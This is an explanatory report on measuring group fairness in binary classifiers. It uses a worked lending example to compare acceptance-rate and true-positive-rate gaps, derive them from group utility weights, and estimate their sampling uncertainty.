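# Measuring group fairness in binary classifiers: acceptance-rate gaps, true-positive-rate gaps and the utility behind them

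## Binary decisions, groups and base rates

A binary classifier is a rule that puts each case into one of two classes. When the cases are people and the classes are "accept" and "reject", the classifier helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a follow-up medical test. According to *Fairmetrics* (2025), a paper that introduces a software package for fairness checks, such classification is still prevalent in loan approval, hiring and disease screening, and group fairness is the most widely used framework for assessing it. To measure group fairness, an analyst picks a rate that matters to the people concerned, computes it for each group (women and men, say) and calculates the difference between groups.

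Two of these differences come up often. The acceptance-rate gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier accepts their members. The true-positive-rate gap is the same difference among qualified members only, such as people who would repay a loan. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, reports both and calls such gaps standard in fairness evaluations of binary classifiers. The two gaps can differ widely for the same classifier and the same people.

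### From a score to a decision

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses "decision-maker" for the body that uses the classifier and "decision subjects" for the people it decides about. Its example is a bank that must grant or refuse a loan without knowing whether the applicant will repay. D is the decision, with D = 1 for accept and D = 0 for reject, and Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. A person with Y = 1 is "qualified", which means only that they have the outcome the classifier tries to predict.

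Because the bank cannot see Y when it decides, it works from what it can see, such as income and credit history. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, set out the usual sequence. From past cases the decision-maker builds a model that gives each new applicant a score s between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1 for someone with that record. It then fixes a threshold t and accepts everyone whose score reaches it:

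D = 1 if s ≥ t, and D = 0 otherwise.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the decision-maker. If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, the best threshold is one half, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. If wrongly accepting someone is worse, the threshold should be higher. Suppose a lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses c on a default. Accepting an applicant who will repay with probability p then earns pg − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when p is greater than c/(c + g). In the chapter's example, a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender should accept only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 6/7, or about 86%.

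Real thresholds are often cruder than this. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) studied credit scores that run from 300 to 850, and noted that lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, had the same minimum in its automated underwriting system until its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed it for new loan files created on or after 16 November 2025. The system now relies on its own analysis of risk factors. It still has to determine whether a loan is eligible, so someone with the right data could compute the same gaps for it.

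### The recorded outcome and the groups

Analysts use a recorded outcome as a label for whether a person was qualified, because they can't observe qualification directly, and someone has to choose how to define that label. In the data that Hardt and colleagues used, a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, the defaulters were the people who fell 90 days or more behind on any of their accounts over the next 18 to 24 months. The Federal Reserve, which published the data, worded the measure more broadly. In the passage that *Classification* quotes, a public record item or a new collection agency account also counted against a person.

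The definition of default can greatly change the share of people who count as qualified. A score of 620 corresponded to an 18% rate of default on any account, but only about a 2% chance of default on an individual new loan. At that cut-off, 82% of people are qualified by the first definition and about 98% by the second.

Most lending data also lacks outcomes for rejected applicants because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The worked example below assumes a correct recorded outcome for every applicant, accepted or not.

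The groups are defined by an attribute such as race or sex. A gap can appear even if the classifier does not use that attribute. Many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and *Classification* shows that a model with enough of them can predict the group quite accurately, so deleting the attribute from the input may change very little. The analyst still needs to know each person's group to measure the gap.

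A "group" here includes only the people the classifier assessed, who in lending are the applicants. If a lender advertised only in some neighbourhoods, or discouraged some people from applying, those who never applied as a result appear in none of the rates. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model can meet a fairness criterion on its applicants even if the process that produced those applicants was unfair.

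### Four cells

With two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, every applicant falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix. A qualified applicant whom the classifier accepts is a true positive, and one whom it rejects is a false negative. An unqualified applicant is a false positive if accepted and a true negative if rejected. "Positive" means that the classifier accepted the applicant, and "true" means that the decision matched the outcome.

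All the later calculations use the same example, with invented, round numbers. Groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants. In group A, 600 are qualified, and the bank's classifier accepts 480 of them and 80 of the 400 unqualified applicants. In group B, 300 are qualified, and the classifier accepts 210 of them and 70 of the 700 unqualified applicants.

| | A: accepted | A: rejected | A: total | B: accepted | B: rejected | B: total |
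|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified (Y = 1) | 480 | 120 | 600 | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Unqualified (Y = 0) | 80 | 320 | 400 | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| All applicants | 560 | 440 | 1,000 | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

### Four rates

The rest of this report uses four fractions from this table. The notation is close to that in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026). G is a person's group, g is a particular group (A or B), and the vertical bar means "given that".

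- The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified: π_g = P(Y = 1 | G = g). In group A it is 600/1,000, or 0.60.
- The acceptance rate is the share of a group that the classifier accepts: P(D = 1 | G = g). In group A it is 560/1,000, or 0.56.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's qualified members that the classifier accepts: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g). In group A it is 480/600, or 0.80.
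- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of a group's unqualified members that the classifier accepts: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). In group A it is 80/400, or 0.20.

The base rate describes the applicants, so it is the same under any classifier. The other three rates describe the classifier's decisions and differ in which applicants are counted in the denominator. Each gap is group A's rate minus group B's.

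| Rate | Counted among | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all applicants | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | all applicants | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| True-positive rate | qualified applicants | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate | unqualified applicants | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A positive gap means a higher rate in group A. Many papers, including *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, report the absolute difference, which is convenient for ranking models but hides which group has the lower rate. Others divide one rate by the other, which gives a ratio of 0.5 when group B's acceptance rate is half of group A's.

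Mitchell and colleagues complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in 2020, and papers still use different names for the same measures. The acceptance rate is also called the selection rate, the positive-prediction rate or the statistical rate, and the TPR is also called recall or sensitivity. A classifier satisfies statistical parity, which many authors call demographic parity, when its acceptance-rate gap is zero. It satisfies equal opportunity, a term from Hardt and colleagues, when its TPR gap is zero. They reasoned that people who pay back their loans should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Using the same cut-off for everybody does not guarantee this. In the 2003 credit data, Black people who did not default were much less likely to meet a common threshold of 620 than white or Asian people who did not default.

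Two other criteria are also common. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when its TPR and its FPR are both equal across groups. It satisfies predictive parity when the same share of the people it accepts is qualified in each group. The bank's classifier fails both. Its TPRs and FPRs differ between groups, and 480 of the 560 applicants it accepts in group A are qualified (86%), against 210 of 280 in group B (75%). This share is easy to confuse with the TPR, which has the same numerator but divides by the number of qualified applicants, 600 in group A.

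The word "positive" can mislead too, because in some fields it marks the bad outcome. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. There Y = 1 means that the person reoffended and a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a high rate of positives is bad for a group. The base rates in Chouldechova's data are the shares of defendants who reoffended, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

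In lending terms, a low-risk label counts as acceptance and not reoffending counts as being qualified. The base rates become 49% and 61%, and the TPR becomes one minus Chouldechova's false-positive rate. The best-known complaint about COMPAS is then about a TPR gap. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label.

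### One classifier, two answers

The bank's classifier favours group A by 28 percentage points when measured by acceptance rates and by 10 when measured by true-positive rates (TPRs). The contrast is sharper in numbers of people. To match group A's acceptance rate, the bank would have to accept 280 more of group B's applicants, which would double the number it accepts now. To match group A's TPR, it would have to accept 30 more of group B's qualified applicants, 240 instead of 210. Both calculations are correct and use the same 2,000 decisions.

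The true-positive-rate gap can be larger than the acceptance-rate gap. The online teaching text *Group Fairness Metrics* trains a classifier on synthetic hiring data. The classifier accepts 23% of male applicants and 11% of non-binary applicants, a gap of 12 percentage points. Among applicants recorded as hired in the data, it accepts 81% of the men and 64% of the non-binary applicants, a gap of 17 points. An analyst who looked only at acceptance rates would underestimate the difference in how the classifier treats suitable candidates.

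Two measures of one classifier can differ widely, partly because the acceptance rate depends on a group's base rate, as Asiaee and Aryan note, while the TPR and FPR do not. They also differ because each gap is a difference in average utility between the groups under its own assumptions about what is a benefit and whom to count.

A reader who follows the example of the bank's 2,000 applicants to the end will be able to write down those assumptions, estimate both gaps from a sample, calculate how much of a difference unequal base rates make unavoidable, and test whether the recorded outcomes are reliable. The reader will then face questions that can't be settled by a formula alone: what a gap shows about unfair treatment, which gap suits the case, whether to move a threshold to close it, and whether doing so leaves the people in group B better off.

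## Writing fairness as a difference in group utility

The acceptance-rate gap and the true-positive-rate gap are two cases of one general measure. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) builds this measure from two questions that an analyst has to answer before calculating anything: how much good or harm a decision does to the person it concerns, and which people in each group to compare. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) restates the measure with small changes.

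### Weights, a conditioning event and an average

The analyst starts with four utility weights, one for each cell of the confusion matrix. The weight w(d,y) is the value to a person of decision d when their outcome is y. For a qualified person, w(1,1) is the value of acceptance and w(0,1) is the value of rejection. For an unqualified person, the corresponding values are w(1,0) and w(0,0). Benefits are positive and harms are negative. The weights reflect the applicants' interests and exclude the bank's profits and losses, which determined its threshold.

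The utility of one person is then

u = w(1,1)·d·y + w(1,0)·d·(1 − y) + w(0,1)·(1 − d)·y + w(0,0)·(1 − d)·(1 − y).

Because d and y are each either 0 or 1, three of the four products are always zero, and the formula reduces to the one weight that applies. For a qualified applicant whom the bank rejects, that weight is w(0,1).

The conditioning event E determines which members of each group are compared. It might include everyone or only the qualified. Baumann and colleagues call the feature behind this choice a "claim differentiator" because it separates people who have different moral claims to the benefit. Need, merit or desert might justify separating them.

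The group utility U(g) is the average weight among the members of group g who satisfy E:

U(g) = Σ w(d,y) · P(D = d, Y = y | G = g, E),

where the sum runs over the four combinations of d and y. Baumann uses an average instead of a total because groups can differ greatly in size. If group B had 100 applicants instead of 1,000, its total benefit would be far below group A's even if the bank treated both groups identically.

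The last step is to take the absolute difference, |U(A) − U(B)|, which is zero when the two averages are equal. The examples below use the signed difference, U(A) − U(B).

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026), a mathematical paper, similarly defines unfairness as the absolute difference between two groups' average losses, which it calls "risks". It treats statistical parity and equal opportunity as special cases.

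### Deriving the two gaps

For the acceptance-rate gap, set both acceptance weights to 1, set both rejection weights to 0, and let E be everyone. The rejection terms vanish, which leaves

U(g) = P(D = 1, Y = 1 | G = g) + P(D = 1, Y = 0 | G = g) = P(D = 1 | G = g).

This is the group's acceptance rate, so the gap in the running example is 0.28, as before.

For the true-positive-rate gap, keep the same weights and let E be the qualified, Y = 1. No unqualified person is left in the average, so

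U(g) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g),

which is the group's TPR, and the gap is 0.10. The weights w(1,0) and w(0,0) have dropped out, and the analyst could give them any value without changing the result.

Both works by Baumann contain a misprint in the weights behind the TPR, which they give as w(1,1) = w(0,1) = 1. With those weights, a qualified person has a utility of 1 whether the bank accepts or rejects them, so the gap is zero for every classifier. The correct weights are w(1,1) = 1 and w(0,1) = 0, and the formal result in the 2023 paper requires the two weights to differ.

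Other common measures follow from other choices of weights and conditioning event.

| Rate | Weight of 1 | Weight of 0 | Conditioning event | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | acceptance | rejection | everyone | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| True-positive rate | acceptance | rejection | the qualified | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| False-positive rate | acceptance | rejection | the unqualified | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
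| Share qualified among the accepted | being qualified | being unqualified | the accepted | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The last row gives the rate that predictive parity compares across groups. Everyone in that comparison has a loan, so the decision is the same for all of them and the weight can depend only on whether they repay. An analyst can also define E by a feature other than Y or D, such as a particular income band, and compare acceptance rates within that band.

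### Which changes to the weights matter

Nobody can say exactly what a loan is worth to an applicant, but for these two gaps the exact value matters less than one might expect. Suppose acceptance is worth a to every applicant and rejection is worth r. Then, counting everyone,

U(g) = r + (a − r) · P(D = 1 | G = g).

When the analyst subtracts one group's utility from the other's, r cancels:

U(A) − U(B) = (a − r) × (acceptance-rate gap).

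Adding a constant to all the weights therefore doesn't change the gap, and multiplying them by a constant multiplies the gap by the same constant. The same holds for the TPR gap, where the multiplier is w(1,1) − w(0,1).

Suppose a loan is worth $5,000 to whoever gets it and a rejected applicant loses $200 in fees and time. The average applicant gains $2,712 in group A and $1,256 in group B. This $1,456 difference is the $5,200 between acceptance and rejection multiplied by the acceptance-rate gap of 0.28. Among qualified applicants, the true-positive-rate gap of 0.10 gives a difference of $520. Since the scale is arbitrary, the analyst can set the utility of rejection to 0 and acceptance to 1 and compare the rates directly.

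If acceptance is worse for people than rejection, a − r is negative and the sign of the gap flips. The absolute value does not show this, so an analyst who reports only that value should first check that people prefer acceptance.

Two other kinds of change do alter the result. The first makes the value of acceptance depend on the outcome, since a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than no loan. For example, a repaid loan could have a weight of 1, a default −3 and any rejection 0. The average over everyone in group A is then (480 − 3 × 80)/1,000 = 0.24, and in group B it is (210 − 3 × 70)/1,000 = 0. The gap of 0.24 is close to the acceptance-rate gap of 0.28, because the bank accepts nearly the same number of unqualified people in each group. But with these weights the average applicant in group B gains nothing from the bank's lending, which neither the acceptance-rate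 gap nor the TPR gap would show.

Baumann and colleagues make a similar point with a hypothetical cancer drug that helps some patients and causes severe side effects in others. They measure utility in disability-adjusted life years, a unit of lost health. A treated patient without side effects gets 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a treated patient with side effects −0.8. If a patient avoids side effects with probability p, the expected utility of treatment is −0.8(1 − p), which is higher than −0.4 only if p is above one half. If a hospital equalises treatment rates by treating more patients whose p is below one half, it shrinks the acceptance-rate gap but lowers those patients' expected utility.

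The other change is to let the weights differ between groups. If a loan is worth twice as much to people in group B, perhaps because they have fewer other ways to borrow, the weight of acceptance could be 2 for group B and 1 for group A. Both groups then have an average utility of 0.56, so the utility gap is zero, although the bank still accepts members of group A twice as often. Baumann and colleagues trace the case for such weights to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources do not give everyone the same ability to live as they choose. Once weights vary by group, the utility gap is no longer a multiple of either rate gap.

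### Counting everyone or only the qualified

Suppose that every qualified applicant ought to get a loan, but a bank's classifier rejects 120 qualified applicants in group A and 90 in group B. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, see group fairness measures as a way to study such failures. They argue that theories of just distribution mostly concern what individuals should receive, and that no real system gives every individual exactly that. A group measure can show whether the shortfalls affect one group more than another.

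Which group is worse off depends on whether the analyst divides the failures by the number of qualified applicants or by the number of all applicants. As a share of qualified applicants, failures come to 20% in group A and 30% in group B, so group B is worse off by 10 points, which is the TPR gap measured in rejections. As a share of all applicants, they come to 12% in group A and 9% in group B, so group A is worse off by 3 points.

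The second calculation corresponds to a weight of −1 for rejecting a qualified person and 0 for everything else, with E set to everyone. A group's average cost is then

P(D = 0, Y = 1 | G = g) = π_g · (1 − TPR_g),

or 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for group A and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 for group B. Each qualified person in group A is less likely to face rejection, but group A has twice as many qualified people, and the larger number outweighs the lower risk.

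Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use this unconditional form in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They study a lender whose decisions change applicants' later credit scores, and ask when a policy that gave more weight to fairness would have turned out better for both the lender and the applicants. They measure each group's burden in two ways, both averaged over the whole group. The first assigns the same burden to every rejection, which recovers statistical parity exactly. If each rejection counts as 1, the burden is 0.44 for group A and 0.72 for group B, again a difference of 0.28. The second counts only rejections of qualified people, and they describe the result as "a variant of equality of opportunity".

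The word "variant" matters here. If the base rates were equal, the unconditional cost would rank the groups exactly as the TPR does. When they are unequal, the two can point in opposite directions, and a bank that equalised the unconditional cost could make the TPR gap worse. To bring group A's cost down to 0.09, the bank in the example would accept 30 more of group A's qualified applicants. Group A's TPR would rise to 510/600 = 0.85, and the TPR gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.15. If the bank instead rejected 30 more qualified applicants in group B, the gap would grow to 0.20. More generally, the two costs are equal when

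(1 − TPR_A) / (1 − TPR_B) = π_B / π_A.

With base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, this means the classifier rejects qualified people in group B twice as often as qualified people in group A.

The choice of form can even change which group counts as disadvantaged. Valdrighi and colleagues define the disadvantaged group as the one with the higher average cost under the policy that is best for the lender. If the bank's classifier were that policy, the disadvantaged group would be A if the cost counted only rejections of qualified people, and B if it counted all rejections.

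The unconditional cost counts every applicant, so it is a reasonable measure of how much a community loses per applicant through mistaken rejections. But it depends on the group's base rate as well as the classifier's mistakes, so it cannot be used to compare how the bank treats qualified people in different groups.

The unconditional form also depends on whether the analyst assigns a utility of −1 to rejecting a qualified person or +1 to accepting one, even though acceptance improves a qualified person's position by 1 either way. With the second choice, the average utility over everyone in group g is π_g · TPR_g, which is 0.48 in group A and 0.21 in group B. Group A is then better off by 0.27, whereas with the first choice it was worse off by 0.03.

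The gaps differ because the benefit version adds 1 to both weights for qualified people and nothing to the weights for unqualified people. This raises each group's average by its base rate, so the gap changes by the difference in base rates, 0.30. If the analyst counts only qualified people, both versions give a gap of 0.10. A constant drops out of the gap only when the analyst adds it for every person in the comparison, which means adding it to all four weights when E is everyone.

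### Differences and ratios

Baumann distinguishes a fairness criterion, which a classifier either meets or fails, from a fairness metric, which measures how far the classifier is from meeting the criterion. A metric can compare two group utilities by subtraction or by division. Equal utilities give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1, but when utilities are unequal, the two methods can give different impressions of how serious the inequality is. In the running example, the TPR gap and the FPR gap are both 0.10, but group B's TPR is 88% of group A's, while its FPR is 50% of group A's.

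The best-known ratio test is the "80% rule" of the American legal literature. Hardt and colleagues describe one formal version, in which a classifier has a disparate impact if the protected group's acceptance rate is no more than 0.8 times the other group's. The test is one-sided, so a classifier passes if the protected group's rate is higher. If group B is the protected group, the bank's classifier fails because its acceptance-rate ratio is 0.5. Its TPR ratio of 0.88 would pass the same cut-off.

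Ratios are useful when rates are low. If a company hires 2% of one group's applicants and 1% of another's, the difference is only one percentage point, but applicants in the second group have half the chance of being hired.

For utilities in general, ratios have the drawback that adding a constant to all the weights changes the ratio, although multiplying them by a constant does not. With a loan worth $5,000 and no cost of rejection, group B's average gain is 50% of group A's. With a $200 cost of rejection, it is 46%. The ratio also changes if we compare rejection rates instead of acceptance rates. Group A's rejection rate is 61% of group B's, although the difference between the groups is 0.28 either way. If a default has a weight below −3, group B's average is negative and the ratio has no useful meaning.

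A ratio therefore makes sense only if zero utility has a definite meaning. An acceptance rate meets this condition, because zero means that the bank accepts nobody. A difference is safer than a ratio when utility is measured on a scale of benefit and harm whose zero point the analyst chose for convenience.

### Average utility or a minimum level

An average lets large gains for some people offset losses for others. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, propose comparing the share of each group whose welfare reaches a minimum level τ. A decision rule satisfies their version of statistical parity when

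P(W ≥ τ | G = A) = P(W ≥ τ | G = B),

where W is a person's welfare under the rule. They give two reasons for using a threshold. It stays closest to ordinary statistical parity, which the definition reproduces if W is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection and τ is 1. It also separates the question of how a decision affects people from the question of what counts as an acceptable result. Two cities might both measure welfare by income, for example, and still set different minimum incomes.

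The share of people whose weight is at least a threshold τ is a special case of group utility. It is the average that results if the analyst replaces every weight of at least τ with 1 and every lower weight with 0. This recoding discards how far above or below τ each person's weight is.

The choice of τ can change which group is better off. Suppose a repaid loan has a utility of 1, a rejection 0 and a default −3. If τ is 1, only people who repay a loan reach it, which is 48% of group A and 21% of group B. If τ is 0, everyone who avoids default reaches it, which is 92% of group A and 93% of group B, so group B is slightly better off. Average utility is higher in group A, at 0.24 compared with 0 in group B.

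Blandin and Kash tested their measure on 1,000 German loan records, comparing men with women. The dataset assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good credit risk, 5 to accepting a bad one and 0 to a correct decision. They defined welfare as the negative of this cost and set the minimum, τ, at −1, so a person falls below it only by defaulting. They compared decision trees with support vector machines, each in an ordinary version and one with inputs adjusted for fairness. The support vector machines were more accurate and came closer to equal acceptance rates and equal TPRs. The decision trees had lower costs and did better on the welfare measure, because they led to fewer defaults and spread them more evenly between men and women.

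This shows that the ranking of real classifiers can depend on the utility weights. It is weaker evidence that the decision trees were fairer, because Blandin and Kash assumed that applicants share the lender's costs, and under their threshold, rejecting a creditworthy applicant counts as an acceptable result. A lender that rejected everybody would score perfectly because it would cause no defaults.

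For some purposes, neither an average nor a threshold is enough. Blandin and Kash give the example of a company that could equalise average pay between two groups by paying a few senior members of a minority very highly and underpaying the rest. A salary threshold would equalise only the share of each group paid above that level. Detecting unequal pay at every level requires comparing the whole distribution of pay in each group. This test is much stricter and, for some definitions of welfare, may be impossible to pass.

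### Moral choices and arithmetic

Once the analyst has fixed the weights, the groups and the conditioning event, the size of the gap is a matter of arithmetic. The choice of units is too, as long as the analyst uses differences and adds any constant to the utility of everyone in the comparison. The weights, the groups, the conditioning event and any minimum level τ are moral choices that more data about the bank's decisions would not settle. Baumann and colleagues advise choosing groups whose membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome, so that the measure does not pick up accidental correlations.

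Aiming for equality is also a moral choice. An analyst could instead aim to make the worse-off group as well off as possible.

According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that demands equal TPRs for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who would repay, that only those people have a claim to one, and that equality is worth having even if it leaves both men and women worse off. They think all three assumptions are open to dispute. A bank might, for example, have some responsibility for what happens to the people who default.

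Requiring equal acceptance rates assumes instead that everyone has an equal claim, whether or not they would repay, and that a loan benefits a person who defaults as much as one who repays. Someone who accepts the first assumption but rejects the second should keep everyone in the comparison and change the weight given to default. The resulting measure would be neither the acceptance-rate gap nor the TPR gap.

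## Estimating the two gaps from data

The gaps of 0.28 and 0.10 are exact for these 2,000 applicants. But the question is usually how the classifier treats applicants in general, including people who have yet to apply. The 2,000 are then a sample, and another 2,000 from the same population would give somewhat different gaps.

The sample should exclude anyone whose records were used to build the classifier, since a model usually predicts those records better than new ones. Estimating the acceptance-rate gap requires each person's group and decision. Estimating the TPR gap also requires the recorded outcome, which may be missing or wrong. The usual estimate, set out in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), replaces population shares with sample shares.

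### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far it typically falls from the true value because of chance in sampling. For a difference between two independent proportions, it is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ],

where p_A and p_B are the two rates and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in their denominators. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the analyst drew many samples, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, prove this for the acceptance-rate gap in large samples and extend the result to the TPR gap and to ratios.

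For the acceptance-rate gap in the running example, both denominators are 1,000:

SE = √(0.56 × 0.44/1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72/1,000) = 0.021.

The interval is 0.28 ± 0.04. For the TPR gap, the denominators are the 600 and 300 qualified applicants:

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20/600 + 0.70 × 0.30/300) = 0.031.

The interval is 0.10 ± 0.06, or 0.04 to 0.16. The TPR gap is smaller than the acceptance-rate gap and also less certain.

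With 100 applicants per group and the same rates, the acceptance-rate gap would be 0.28 ± 0.13, which is still clearly above zero. The TPR gap would be 0.10 ± 0.19. That interval runs from −0.09 to 0.29, so the analyst could not tell from the sample which group has the higher TPR. At these rates, the analyst would need about 370 applicants per group for the interval to exclude zero.

Most of the uncertainty in the TPR gap comes from group B, which has half as many qualified applicants as group A. If only 50 of group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified and the bank accepted 35 of them, the TPR would still be 0.70, but the interval for the gap would widen to 0.10 ± 0.13. The TPR gap is least certain for small groups with low base rates, and a large total sample can hide the problem. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) advises auditors to judge reliability by the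 number of people with the relevant outcome in each group. Finding 500 qualified people in one group and 2,000 in another may require sampling far more than 2,500 people.

### Very small groups

Estimated rates can be coarse or undefined in very small samples. If group B's sample contains three qualified people, its TPR can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that the TPR is undefined if the sample contains no qualified people, whereas the acceptance rate is defined for any sample with at least one person. When 5% of a group is qualified, a random sample of 50 has an 8% chance of including no qualified people.

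The standard error can also be far too small when everyone in a group receives the same decision. Ferrara and colleagues give an example from Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One group in their test data had only two members, yet the formula gave an interval of −0.204 to −0.192 for the gap between that group's acceptance rate and everyone else's. The interval is so narrow because an estimated rate of 0 or 1 makes p(1 − p) zero, as if the group's rate were known exactly. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recalculates the gap each time, gave the same interval because resampling two people with the same decision always produces two people with that decision.

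For such groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of plausible rates and updates it with the data. For the same two people, this interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. They switch to this method when any of the four counts of accepted and rejected people is below 30. Some groups are still too small for any result to be conclusive. If a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before their test can show that the group is disadvantaged.

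### How much the gaps vary in practice

To see how sampling affects whether a gap is judged a problem, Ferrara and colleagues divided the Adult and COMPAS data at random 20 times. Each time they trained a classifier on two thirds of the records and measured gaps on the rest. They compared a fixed cut-off, which flagged any acceptance-rate gap larger than 0.1 in either direction, with a test of whether the interval excluded zero.

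For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed cut-off flagged a problem in about half of the 20 splits, but the interval included zero in all of them. For a larger group, the estimates also fell on both sides of the cut-off, but the interval excluded zero in every split. The interval test also gave different results across splits for one group in the Adult data. The intervals were wider for the TPR gap.

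*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports the same contrast for models trained on Adult with three random seeds. Each seed changed both the data split and the training. For an ordinary logistic regression, the acceptance-rate gap between men and women averaged 19.0 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.7, while the TPR gap averaged 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 4.8. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but a small neural network showed the same pattern.

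Some of this variation comes from retraining, which the standard error above leaves out because it treats the classifier as fixed. But sampling alone can also change the estimates a great deal. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) trained a single classifier, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people and recalculated its fairness measures each time. The measures varied widely on some data, including a set of home-equity credit records.

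### Testing against zero or against a tolerance

A test against zero has its own weakness, because it will flag a gap of half a percentage point if the sample is large enough. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) instead tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance. It calculates a lower bound for the gap and declares a violation only if the bound is above the tolerance.

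A simple 95% confidence version of this bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. For the TPR gap in the running example, it is 0.10 − 0.051 = 0.049. If the tolerance is 0.05, the sample gives enough evidence to conclude that group A has the higher TPR, but not quite enough to conclude that the gap exceeds the tolerance. The bound for the acceptance-rate gap is 0.245, well above the tolerance.

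This rule protects the bank against false accusations but misses some real violations. Tang and colleagues propose more sensitive tests for early screening, where an extra warning does less harm than a missed problem. Under either approach, an inconclusive result isn't evidence that the gap is acceptable. With 100 applicants per group, the data would be compatible with a TPR gap of 0.29.

Verdicts close to a cut-off can also change with the numerical settings under which the models run, such as the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) changed only these settings and examined 60 pass-fail verdicts with a cut-off of 0.05. Six verdicts changed, all of them among the 17 whose interval contained 0.05, but this pattern did not hold in a later check that used a different decision threshold.

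### Signed gaps, absolute gaps and ratios

Taking the absolute value of a gap makes it too large on average. If two groups have equal true rates, chance will put group A ahead in some samples and group B ahead in others, and the signed gaps average to zero. The absolute gaps are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Ceross and Zhu calculated the effect exactly for two groups whose true rates are both 0.5. With 25 people in one group and 100 in the other, the average absolute gap is 8.9 percentage points. With 500 and 2,000, it is still 2.0 points.

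By the same reasoning, the average absolute TPR gap for the sample of 100 applicants per group is about 8 points even if both true rates are 0.75, so an observed gap of 10 points would not be surprising.

The bias can also distort comparisons over time, because it is largest when the true gap is near zero. Suppose a model update raises the true gap from 0 to 5 points. With groups of 500 and 2,000 people, the estimated increase averages only 3.05 points, because chance inflates the earlier gap by 2 points and barely affects the later one. Ceross and Zhu show that averaging over more periods narrows the spread of the estimates but does not remove the bias.

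The ratios of group B's rate to group A's, 0.50 for acceptance and 0.875 for the TPR, need intervals as well. Statisticians usually calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

SE(log ratio) = √[ (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) ].

This gives 0.45 to 0.56 for the acceptance ratio and 0.80 to 0.95 for the TPR ratio. With 100 applicants per group, the TPR ratio could be from 0.67 to 1.14, a range that includes both 1 (equal rates) and the 0.8 cut-off of the 80% rule.

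### Several groups and intersecting groups

With more than two groups, analysts often report the largest gap between any two of them. This gap grows on average with the number of groups, even when the classifier treats them all alike. Suppose every group has 100 applicants and a true acceptance rate of 0.5. The largest gap will then average about 6 percentage points with two groups and about 15 with ten.

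Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every summary they examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. The bootstrap added to the bias. In a simulation with 100 groups whose true rates differed, its 95% intervals for the variance contained the true value at most 15% of the time. Intervals corrected for chance in both the original sample and the resampling contained it at least 93% of the time. On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that TPRs differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

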